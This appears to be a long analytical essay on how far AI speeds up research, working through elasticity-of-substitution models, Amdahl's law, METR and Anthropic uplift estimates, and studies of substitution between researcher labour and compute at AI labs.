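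Estate agents' output is easier to observe than researchers' output. *Heterogeneous Complementarity and Team Design* uses the complete history of team assignments and results at a leading Chinese property company. Like Bonhomme's study, it estimates, without imposing a formula, how different types of worker combine.

The common production functions did not describe the results well. The agents that best complemented all other types had only middling results on their own. Neither Cobb-Douglas nor CES can produce this pattern if each worker has a single level of ability, because a better worker is then always a better teammate. In simulations, regrouping the same agents raised total output by up to 28.4%.

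Selling property is very different from research, but Bonhomme found something similar among economists. Economists of the lowest type produced slightly less alone than those of the second-lowest type, but almost three times as much when paired with a top economist. Measuring a person's ability may therefore require at least two scores, one for solo work and one for teamwork. An AI lab that chose agents by their scores on solo tasks might miss the ones that work best in teams.

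### Citations, chosen teams and best ideas

Citations measure attention, which is only part of research output. A paper with more authors has more people to publicise it, so some of the apparent benefit of teamwork may come from publicity rather than better research. *Two sides of the same coin* measures the novelty of patents separately from their impact, and finds that star inventors are associated with greater impact but less novelty. Whether stars appear to help their teams may therefore depend on whether a study counts citations or novelty. Small research teams also tend to produce more disruptive work than large ones, and that work takes longer to be recognised.

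The way researchers match projects to coauthors could bias the estimates in either direction. If a professor gave students minor projects and kept the ambitious ones for strong colleagues, mixed teams would produce little because of their projects, and the estimates would exaggerate the harm done by a weak member. If the professor instead took on unknown coauthors only when the idea was unusually good, the estimates would understate the harm.

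Bonhomme assumes that people do not choose partners based on a particular project's prospects, and acknowledges that this is restrictive. When Bonhomme estimated team formation and output together, the share of variation due to interactions between inventors fell from 5% to less than 1%, but strong economists still gained most from working with each other.

Bonhomme's method and Ahmadpoor and Jones's formula also ignore roles within a team. They treat a technician who prepares samples the same way as a scientist who chooses the question. If the scientist's judgement matters much more, a symmetric average of their abilities could give a misleading estimate of how much either depends on the other.

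In some work, the strongest member of a team may decide the result. If one mathematician sees how to prove a theorem, the coauthors do not need to have seen it too. Ahmadpoor and Jones's estimates count against this as a general rule, since it would require a ρ well above one, and no field had a ρ that high. But a formula fitted to millions of ordinary papers may not describe the few breakthroughs that account for much of a field's progress.

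The best idea also matters more when several teams work on the same problem. Members of a team may need one another's work, but one team can succeed even if the others fail. If each of 100 teams has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, however strongly the members of each team depend on one another.

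## How much does research speed up when AI helps with only some of its tasks?

A single researcher's tasks depend on one another, much as the work of colleagues does. Someone who codes ten times faster with AI still has to choose experiments and interpret the results, so their research usually speeds up by less than ten times overall. The gain depends on how much of the job AI helps with, the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, and what the researcher does with the time saved.

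### Time that can move between tasks

Suppose that a researcher gets through a_i units of task i per hour and spends a share t_i of the week on it. A CES function combines the tasks into research output:

$$Y=\left[\sum_i\gamma_i(a_it_i)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

To get the most output, the researcher divides the week so that one more hour is worth the same on every task. That makes γ_i a_i^ρ t_i^(ρ−1) equal across tasks, and solving for time gives

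$$t_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},\qquad c_i=\gamma_i^{\sigma}a_i^{\sigma-1}$$

Putting these shares back into the CES function leaves Y = (Σc_i)^(1/(σ−1)). Now let AI multiply the researcher's speed at task i by s_i, which multiplies c_i by s_i^(σ−1). If w_i is the share of time that went to task i before AI, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{Y'}{Y}=\left(\sum_i w_is_i^{\sigma-1}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

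Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the two-task version. The weights γ_i and the original speeds a_i drop out, so a forecaster needs only the share of time w_i that each task took before AI, the speed-ups s_i, and σ. The overall speed-up is a kind of average of the s_i. At σ = 2 it is the arithmetic average weighted by those shares, and as σ approaches one it becomes the product of the s_i^(w_i), which is the Cobb-Douglas case.

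At σ = 0 the formula becomes

$$\frac{Y'}{Y}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i/s_i}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The denominator is the time the original mix of tasks now takes, as a fraction of the time it used to take. When σ is zero, the researcher needs every task in fixed proportions, so AI helps only by letting the researcher finish the same mix sooner and start on the next batch.

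The table shows what happens when half the job goes ten times faster. The last column is for a researcher who keeps the same schedule as before.

| σ | Output | Time spent on the faster half | Output with the old timetable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8 times | 9% | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 24% | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 50% | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 91% | 4.3 times |

The researcher moves time from the faster half to the bottleneck when tasks are complements, as in Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism, and spends more time on the faster half when tasks are substitutes. Moving time also raises the ceiling on output. If the faster half took no time, output would be 2 times its old level at σ = 0 and 4 times at σ = 0.5, with no limit at σ = 1 or above. The earlier ceiling for a lab with a fixed stock of chips was only 2 times at σ = 0.5, because the lab could not turn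 spare thinking time into chips.

The value of σ hardly matters for small speed-ups, but it does for large ones. Cunningham calculates that a 10% speed-up on half the work raises output by about 5% for any σ between zero and two. A fivefold speed-up on a tenth of the work raises output by 8.7% at σ = 0, 17.5% at σ = 1 and 40% at σ = 2.

Those figures use time shares from before AI. If the task takes a tenth of the week after AI has sped it up, the order reverses, and the gain is 40% at σ = 0 and 8.7% at σ = 2. This is because at σ = 0, where tasks are perfect complements, a task that takes a tenth of the week now took 36% of it before. A study that measures time use only after people have adopted AI can therefore get the effect of σ backwards.

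### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2024. This figure lets outsiders apply the formula to a leading AI company. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated how much the increase might have raised researchers' total output, a factor that METR calls uplift. Kwa's text accompanies METR's interactive page *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* and gives a personal view that some colleagues disagree with.

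The eightfold increase, M, is not the same as the speed-up in coding, s, because researchers may also have changed how long they spend coding. M is the speed-up multiplied by the change in coding's share of the week. In the time formula, that share changes by a factor of s^(σ−1)/U^(σ−1), where U is uplift, so

$$M=\frac{s^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}},\qquad U=\left(ws^{\sigma-1}+1-w\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

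Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI helps only with coding. Setting M = 8 and w = 0.5 leaves two equations in s and U for each value of σ. The row for σ = 0.1 below comes from solving the same equations, and the other rows are Kwa's.

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | about 1 million times | 0.0004% | 2.16 |
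| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift barely changes between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is high, a given speed-up in coding is worth more. But part of the extra code then comes from longer hours of coding, so the speed-up itself must have been smaller. An approximation around σ = 1 has one term for each effect:

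$$\ln U\approx w\ln M+w(1-w)\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln M)^2-\ln M\right](\sigma-1)$$

The squared term represents the greater value of a given speed-up, and −ln M represents the smaller speed-up. They cancel when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that.

As σ nears zero, uplift approaches 2. Coding then takes almost no time, so the researcher has twice as many hours for everything else, and code beyond twice the original amount is nearly worthless. At exactly zero, the researcher would need code and other work in fixed proportions and could use at most twice as much code, so the eightfold increase would be impossible.

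Kwa also uses the table to put a lower limit on σ. If AI speeds up coding by less than 23 times and researchers still spend more than 17% of their time on it, σ must be at least 0.5. This would rule out very strong complementarity between coding and the rest of a researcher's job, but it doesn't limit σ between thinking and chips.

The estimate barely depends on σ only because code output happened to rise eightfold. If it had risen 50-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.7 at σ = 0.5 and 13.5 at σ = 2. The estimate also depends on coding's share of the job, which Kwa set at a half because that was roughly the median of what people found reasonable. Under Cobb-Douglas, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, and 70% gives 4.3. Measuring that share with a time diary from before AI would therefore narrow the uplift estimate far more than a better estimate of σ would.

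The quality of the code matters just as much. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If half of Anthropic's new lines were padding, the true increase would be fourfold and uplift about 2. AI also speeds up work on throwaway code more than work on code that has to be right. When Kwa accounts for this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

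Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, suggests the real increase in useful code might be nearer 2.5 times, which would make uplift about 1.6 under Cobb-Douglas. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5. Both estimates seem defensible, since nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the code. Kwa's figure also leaves out any help from AI with non-coding tasks, which would raise the true number.

### What staff mean by "four times as productive"

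Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

The question is hard to answer partly because "productive" can refer to different baskets of work. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people used to do from the time it saves on the tasks they do now. When half the job goes ten times faster and σ is one, a researcher could truthfully give any of three answers about how much more productive AI makes them. The old tasks would take 1.8 times as long without AI. The new tasks, which include ten times as much of the faster work, would take 5.5 times as long without it. The value of the researcher's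 output is 3.2 times as high as before.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the rise in value lies between the other two if people divide their time sensibly and doubling all their work doubles its value. They borrow the proof from the theory of price indices, where economists face the same problem because shoppers change what they buy when prices change. The gap becomes very large for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Anthropic gives a possible example. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. The fixes cut those errors a thousandfold, so they had some value, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

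Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless. But people may still have chosen different tasks within those projects, and they are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR's own survey of AI users has separate questions about value and speed (METR, 2026).

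The most detailed challenge to the fourfold figure is Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt took the figure to mean that AI was as useful as having all technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely and guessed that the equivalent speedup was about 1.55 times. If the fourfold figure were right, Greenblatt would have expected AI to be able to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

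Greenblatt's estimate of the effect on AI progress uses Cobb-Douglas, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If staff work four times as fast with the same compute, research goes 2.15 times as fast. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would mean staff working about 40 times as fast if its fourfold figure measured the same kind of speed-up.

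Later evidence suggests a larger speed-up than Greenblatt guessed, at least for newer models. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an eleven-week investigation of the company. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none to faster growth in training compute.

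Running Greenblatt's formula backwards gives a rough estimate of the labour speed-up behind METR's figure. If AI caused all of the acceleration, staff must have worked about 4.7 times as fast. If it caused half, they must have worked about 2.6 times as fast.

In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate and a 1.9-fold acceleration could both be right. Suppose the users were thinking of the tasks they do now that they have AI, that AI helps with half the job, and that σ is one. AI must then speed up that half 23-fold, which raises the value of their output 4.8-fold, and Greenblatt's formula gives a 1.9-fold acceleration. The close match is luck, since the half and the σ are guesses and the polls concern only the newest model.

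METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Tasks that lag behind

A laboratory or a whole field can move money between tasks, just as a researcher moves hours. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study AI as a form of automation. As *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes it, machines gradually take over tasks from people, while the productivity of machines and people at any given task stays constant. Tasks not yet automated can hold back growth, but growth can explode if AI automates everything involved in producing both goods and ideas.

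A simple example shows how lagging tasks come to dominate. Suppose that half of a field's budget goes to tasks that get 30% more productive every year, the other half goes to tasks that never improve, and σ is 0.5. The field moves money each year to get the most research:

| Year | Productivity of the improving tasks | Research per dollar | Budget share of the stagnant tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
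| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 14 | 2.5 | 79% |
| 20 | 190 | 3.5 | 93% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 3.8 | 98% |

Research per dollar grows by 9.5% a year in the first decade and by 1% a year in the third, even though the improving tasks keep improving just as fast. By then nearly all the money goes to the stagnant tasks, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. To keep research per dollar growing, the field has to automate some of those tasks.

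### How much of the work AI must take over

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how far AI could speed up a particular field, given the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The idea production function is

$$\dot Z=\zeta Z^{\phi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta},\qquad \theta<0$$

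Z is whatever the field is trying to improve, such as survival after a heart attack, and r(j) is the output of task j. The parameter θ is the same as ρ, so θ = −1 means a σ of 0.5. A research organisation has a fixed budget and uses a machine for a task only if that is cheaper than using people. If machines take a share k of the budget and suddenly become s times as productive, progress speeds up by

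$$\left(ks^{\sigma-1}+1-k\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

This is the time formula with budget shares in place of time shares. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If σ is 0.5 and all of those things became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI accounts for half of that third, and the rest goes on microscopes, buildings and other things AI does not improve, the limit is 1.44 times.

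Taking over more tasks from people has a much larger effect. Let m be the share of tasks that machines do at the start, and h the fraction of human tasks that stay with people. Progress then speeds up by

$$\left(\frac{1-h(1-m)}{m}\,k\,s^{\sigma-1}+h(1-k)\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

The next table applies this to a field in which machines do half the tasks for a third of the money, with σ = 0.5:

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
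| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Research speeds up more when machines become ten times better and take on 80% of human tasks than when they become infinitely good but take on only half. Automating more tasks without improving the machines helps little. Even complete automation makes progress only 2.25 times as fast, because the machines' cost advantage over people is no greater than it was on the tasks they already did.

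Benjamin Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With these numbers, machines would have to take over at least about 53% of human tasks to achieve that, however well they perform them. The threshold falls to about 30% if σ is two-thirds. Under Cobb-Douglas there is no threshold, and making machines a thousand times better at their existing tasks would be enough.

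The evidence for a σ of 0.5 is not strong. Jones relies partly on the study of coauthors by Ahmadpoor and Jones, and acknowledges that it varies people rather than machines. Jones also points out that computers do in a minute regressions that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This would be evidence for a low σ if regressions had once been a large part of the cost of economic research. If they were 1% of it, a trillion-fold improvement would raise output by only 32% even under Cobb-Douglas.

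Jones compares θ = −1 to Amdahl's law because both use a harmonic mean, but if half the work became infinitely fast, output would double under Amdahl's law and quadruple in Jones's model. Amdahl's law sets σ to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the tasks' speed-ups, which already accounts for time moving to the slow tasks. In Jones's model with θ = −1, the mean is of the tasks' outputs, and the organisation then reallocates its budget across tasks as well.

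These numbers probably also vary between fields. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up mathematics and software design much more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to the US economy over several decades. They call tasks weak links when σ is below one, because output depends most on the tasks the economy does worst. In their model, people and machines can replace each other completely within any one task, but tasks cannot easily replace each other. They set σ to 0.5.

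They divide past growth in total factor productivity (output growth that more labour and capital do not explain) as follows:

$$g_{\text{TFP}}=g_Z+g_L+s_K(g_M-g_L)$$

Here g_L and g_M are the rates at which people and machines get better at their tasks, g_Z covers other improvements, and s_K is capital's share of income. They estimate that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people and other sources of productivity combined. With a capital share of 0.35, a 5-point gap adds 1.75 points a year to productivity growth, more than the 1.2% a year by which productivity grew in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. Without the machines' advantage, productivity would have fallen slightly.

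The economy got that benefit only by automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, total factor productivity would have grown essentially not at all since then, even with machines improving just as fast.

As computing became vastly cheaper, computers' share of US income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, which is consistent with σ below one. But the share rose during the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper. Computers were taking on new tasks throughout, which raises their share whatever σ is, so changes in the share are an imperfect test of σ.

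Jones and Tonetti then let research become automated and project the model forward. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more in every scenario, but the acceleration starts very slowly. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without it, and 19% higher by 2060. For the first 75 years, it makes little difference whether people keep a few tasks for ever or machines eventually do everything, although income becomes infinite in finite time if machines do everything.

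These projections are the least secure part of the paper, which warns that its numbers are likely to change. The paper uses ChatGPT's estimates of how fast each sector automated its tasks, and calls them the key weak link in its results. It also calibrates its model to how machines took over people's tasks in past decades. If AI takes over research tasks much faster than earlier machines took over farming and factory tasks, the same σ of 0.5 would allow a much faster acceleration. METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest that this may be happening in AI research, though not yet in the economy at large.

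### Choosing work that AI speeds up

A σ of 0.5 may be right for the tasks within one project, since a drug trial needs both a drug and patients, but much too low for the choice between projects. A lab that wants better AI can pursue it through several projects and put more people on the ones where AI helps most.

Suppose that a lab spends half its budget on each of two lines of research. AI speeds up 90% of the work in one line and 10% in the other, in both cases by ten times, and σ within each line is 0.5. The first line then goes 6.8 times as fast and the second 1.15 times as fast. What the lab gains overall depends on how well one line can replace the other:

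| σ between the two lines | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (the lab needs both equally) | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| Infinite (either will do) | 6.8 |

Even correct estimates of bottlenecks within projects could therefore understate how much a flexible lab gains. This reply is strongest when the goal is broad. An AI company can switch from an approach that needs slow experiments to one that needs mostly code. A charity that wants a malaria vaccine has fewer options, because faster progress in a field like mathematics would not meet its goal.

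Bottlenecks can also shift as people learn to deal with them. As Anthropic's engineers began to merge more code, human review became a bottleneck, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law. It now has Claude review every proposed change first. From a test on past code, Anthropic estimated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. This reduces the load on human reviewers but does not remove it. Staff have also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so deciding what to work on has become a bigger part of the job.

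## How far can researchers' thinking replace computing power in AI research?

A lab can move its staff's hours to whichever task is the bottleneck, but it can't turn those hours into chips. If AI thinking becomes plentiful while hardware stays fixed, the effect on research therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between cognitive labour and research compute. When Epoch AI's researchers raised this problem, they knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from manufacturing.

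### A number from factories

In 2014 the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch's researchers cited the estimate as an example of how common complements are in the rest of the economy. They thought a σ that low would make a software-only acceleration fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, had to guess at the calculation behind that claim. With σ = 0.7 and equal weights, the ceiling on research speed is about 5 times the original speed, and it rises to about 17 times if compute's weight γ is 0.3. This ceiling doesn't limit how far research can eventually get.

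A factory that gets more workers but no more machines has few ways to use the extra workers. Davidson argues that an AI lab has many more ways to use extra researchers without extra compute, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping bad ones early. For example, suppose nine ideas in ten fail, and a careful researcher can spot a failure after a tenth of the training run. The average experiment then uses 19% of the compute it used to, so the lab can test about five times as many ideas on the same chips.

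But once a lab stops every bad run as early as it can, more careful thinking won't save any more compute, and new ideas keep getting harder to find. Davidson accepts that research speed may have a ceiling but thinks one below ten times today's speed is implausible. His best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1. He bases this on thinking through what a lab could do with abundant labour and on talking to AI researchers, not on measurements.

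Davidson also gives an extreme example, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. With unlimited AI researchers, a lab could have them do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so in principle thinking can replace compute completely. I don't think this helps much when hardware is fixed, because AI researchers also run on chips, and simulating a network by reasoning would take far more computation than running it.

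### Twenty-seven observations from four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at AI companies directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one lab in one year, and 11 are from DeepMind.

If labs minimise their costs, σ is the slope of the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute. The estimate uses a separate intercept for each lab, so permanent differences between labs don't affect the slope.

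Most of the data required some guesswork:

| Quantity | Where the figures came from | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | PitchBook's headcounts | They include operations and product staff |
| Wages | DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts for some years, job adverts and salary websites for the rest | Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of them |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each lab was probably using | The exact mix of chips is unknown |
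| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models | Years without a major release reuse the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The ratio comes from one lab in one year |

With research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). So when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This would make thinking and compute strong substitutes, and a fixed amount of compute would not put a ceiling on research.

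Whitfill and Wu then tried a different input. As a lab's largest models grow, the experiments it needs may have to grow with them, so a fixed amount of compute buys fewer useful ones. They therefore counted near-frontier experiments, N:

$$N=\frac{xK}{T}$$

K is research compute and T is the compute the lab uses to train its models. The factor x captures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. One experiment costs rT/x, where r is the price of compute. Substituting N and its price into the cost-minimising condition gives

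$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma)\ln T$$

where w is the wage, L is the number of staff and x stays constant. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, it means that a lab needs experiments and staff in fixed proportions, and extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

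Errors in the data don't seem to explain the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in each variable, based on their own judgment of how uncertain it was, and the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42. Both estimates are still more than two standard errors from one.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

The two versions disagree because compute got cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. A hypothetical lab illustrates how this reverses the result. The price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, training compute and research compute each grow a thousandfold, and the staff grows fourfold.

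Compute per employee has then grown 250-fold as the price of compute has fallen tenfold relative to wages, which implies a σ of 2.4. But the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen a hundredfold relative to wages, and the number of experiments per employee has fallen to a quarter, which implies a σ of only 0.3. The same decisions therefore look like substitution if we think the lab was buying compute, but not if we think it was buying near-frontier experiments.

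Whitfill and Wu tentatively prefer the version with near-frontier experiments. They argue that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the coefficient on relative prices, yet the coefficient falls from 2.58 to −0.10. They accept that this argument isn't conclusive, since adding a control can make an estimate worse if both models are wrong.

I think the argument is weaker than that, because of how they measured research compute. They set K to a third of T in every year, so training compute is on both sides of the equation. It was bound to explain a lot. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at x/3, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge when they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Substituting K = T/3 into the equation leaves

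$$\ln L=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{rT}{w}$$

OpenAI and Anthropic hired rapidly, but if σ were zero, each lab's headcount would never have changed. So either the number of useful experiments grew, or labs don't need staff and experiments in fixed proportions. A σ somewhat above zero would fit this version of the model better than the regression's estimate of −0.10, and it could still be well below one.

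### How much the estimates depend on the assumptions

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions in several ways (standard errors in brackets):

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
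| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Something else, such as better research tools, could have raised both pay and compute per employee. For the last row, Whitfill and Wu used the local wages of skilled workers to isolate changes in pay that had nothing to do with how a lab does research, but this made little difference.

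The results for raw compute are not quite as consistent as the paper suggests when it describes the results as qualitatively similar in every case. When compute prices are calculated differently, σ is 0.89, which is below one but statistically indistinguishable from it. The paper doesn't explain how the price calculation changed. The estimate for 2020 onwards is above one by less than one standard error. So the evidence that raw compute and labour are substitutes is weaker than the main estimate suggests, and some of these results fit Cobb-Douglas. The standard errors may also be too small, because the usual way of calculating them is unreliable with only four firms.

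The raw-compute regression also leaves out better algorithms. If software lets each chip run A times as many useful experiments, the lab's effective compute is AK, and the equation becomes

$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(\sigma-1)\ln A$$

Algorithms improved while compute got cheaper, so a regression that omits algorithmic efficiency (A) mixes up the two effects and pushes the estimate of σ away from one. Suppose that wages relative to compute prices double every two years, and that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated. A measured σ of 2.58 would then correspond to a true σ of about 1.4, so research labor and compute would still be substitutes, but much weaker ones. The estimate for near-frontier experiments doesn't need this correction, because better algorithms make the frontier model and the experiments more efficient by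 the same proportion.

The roughest number in the data is the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute, one third. It comes from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent roughly $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. But $3 billion would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, so much of the "training" was probably experimental. Whitfill and Wu's method also implies that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost only about $30 million.

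The intercept absorbs any error that stays the same over time, but a drift in the ratio of research compute to training compute changes the estimates. In the invented lab above, suppose that research compute had grown five times as much as training compute. The estimate with raw compute would rise from 2.4 to 3.1, and the one with near-frontier experiments would fall from 0.3 to slightly below zero. If research compute had instead grown a fifth as much, the estimates would be 1.7 and 0.65. In this example, a fivefold drift in either direction changes both estimates a lot but doesn't bring either to one.

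Newer disclosures don't give us a better ratio. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic calculated that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. This figure doesn't separate experiments from final training runs.

Finally, the regressions treat all workers as the same. Between 2014 and 2024, a lab could hire more people, but not people who thought fifty times as fast. So even a perfect estimate of σ from those years might not apply to AI researchers who are faster or more capable than any human.

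### Do experiments have to be near the frontier?

Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments at a given level of capability, but a sceptic could argue that only near-frontier experiments matter. If each one takes 1% of a lab's compute, the lab can run at most 100 at once, however efficient its algorithms become.

Forethought's note replies that if near-frontier experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute during that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly.

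This seems like a good reply to anyone who thinks σ is close to zero and x is constant, because hiring more researchers then couldn't have made up for the missing experiments. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks researchers got better at extrapolating, since x would then have risen as K/T fell. It also assumes that we can measure algorithmic progress separately from the growth of training runs.

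Gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from gains from more computing power, because some algorithms help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a network at a time, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A lab that discovers the method and then scales up will credit the algorithm with a gain that the lab wouldn't have got on fixed hardware.

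The correction might be modest. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with three times as many in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, which looks like a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. If the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the real difference to be small because companies probably measure progress every few months, so training runs have little time to grow between measurements. That is a guess about company practice, and Davidson wants companies to publish the data.

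Scale-dependent algorithms can also make small experiments misleading. A lab that tested mixture of experts only at 10^20 operations might drop it because the gain was so small. Testing at several small scales might work better. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in scale, tests at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations would show gains of about 1.1, 1.4 and 1.8. The lab could project from these to a gain of 4 at full scale, and the three tests together would use about a thousandth of the compute of one full-size run. But this approach would fail for an algorithm that makes results worse below a certain scale.

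In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes how researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning.

Pretraining loss is much less useful for forecasting gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A lab needs some other measure to predict such gains from small experiments.

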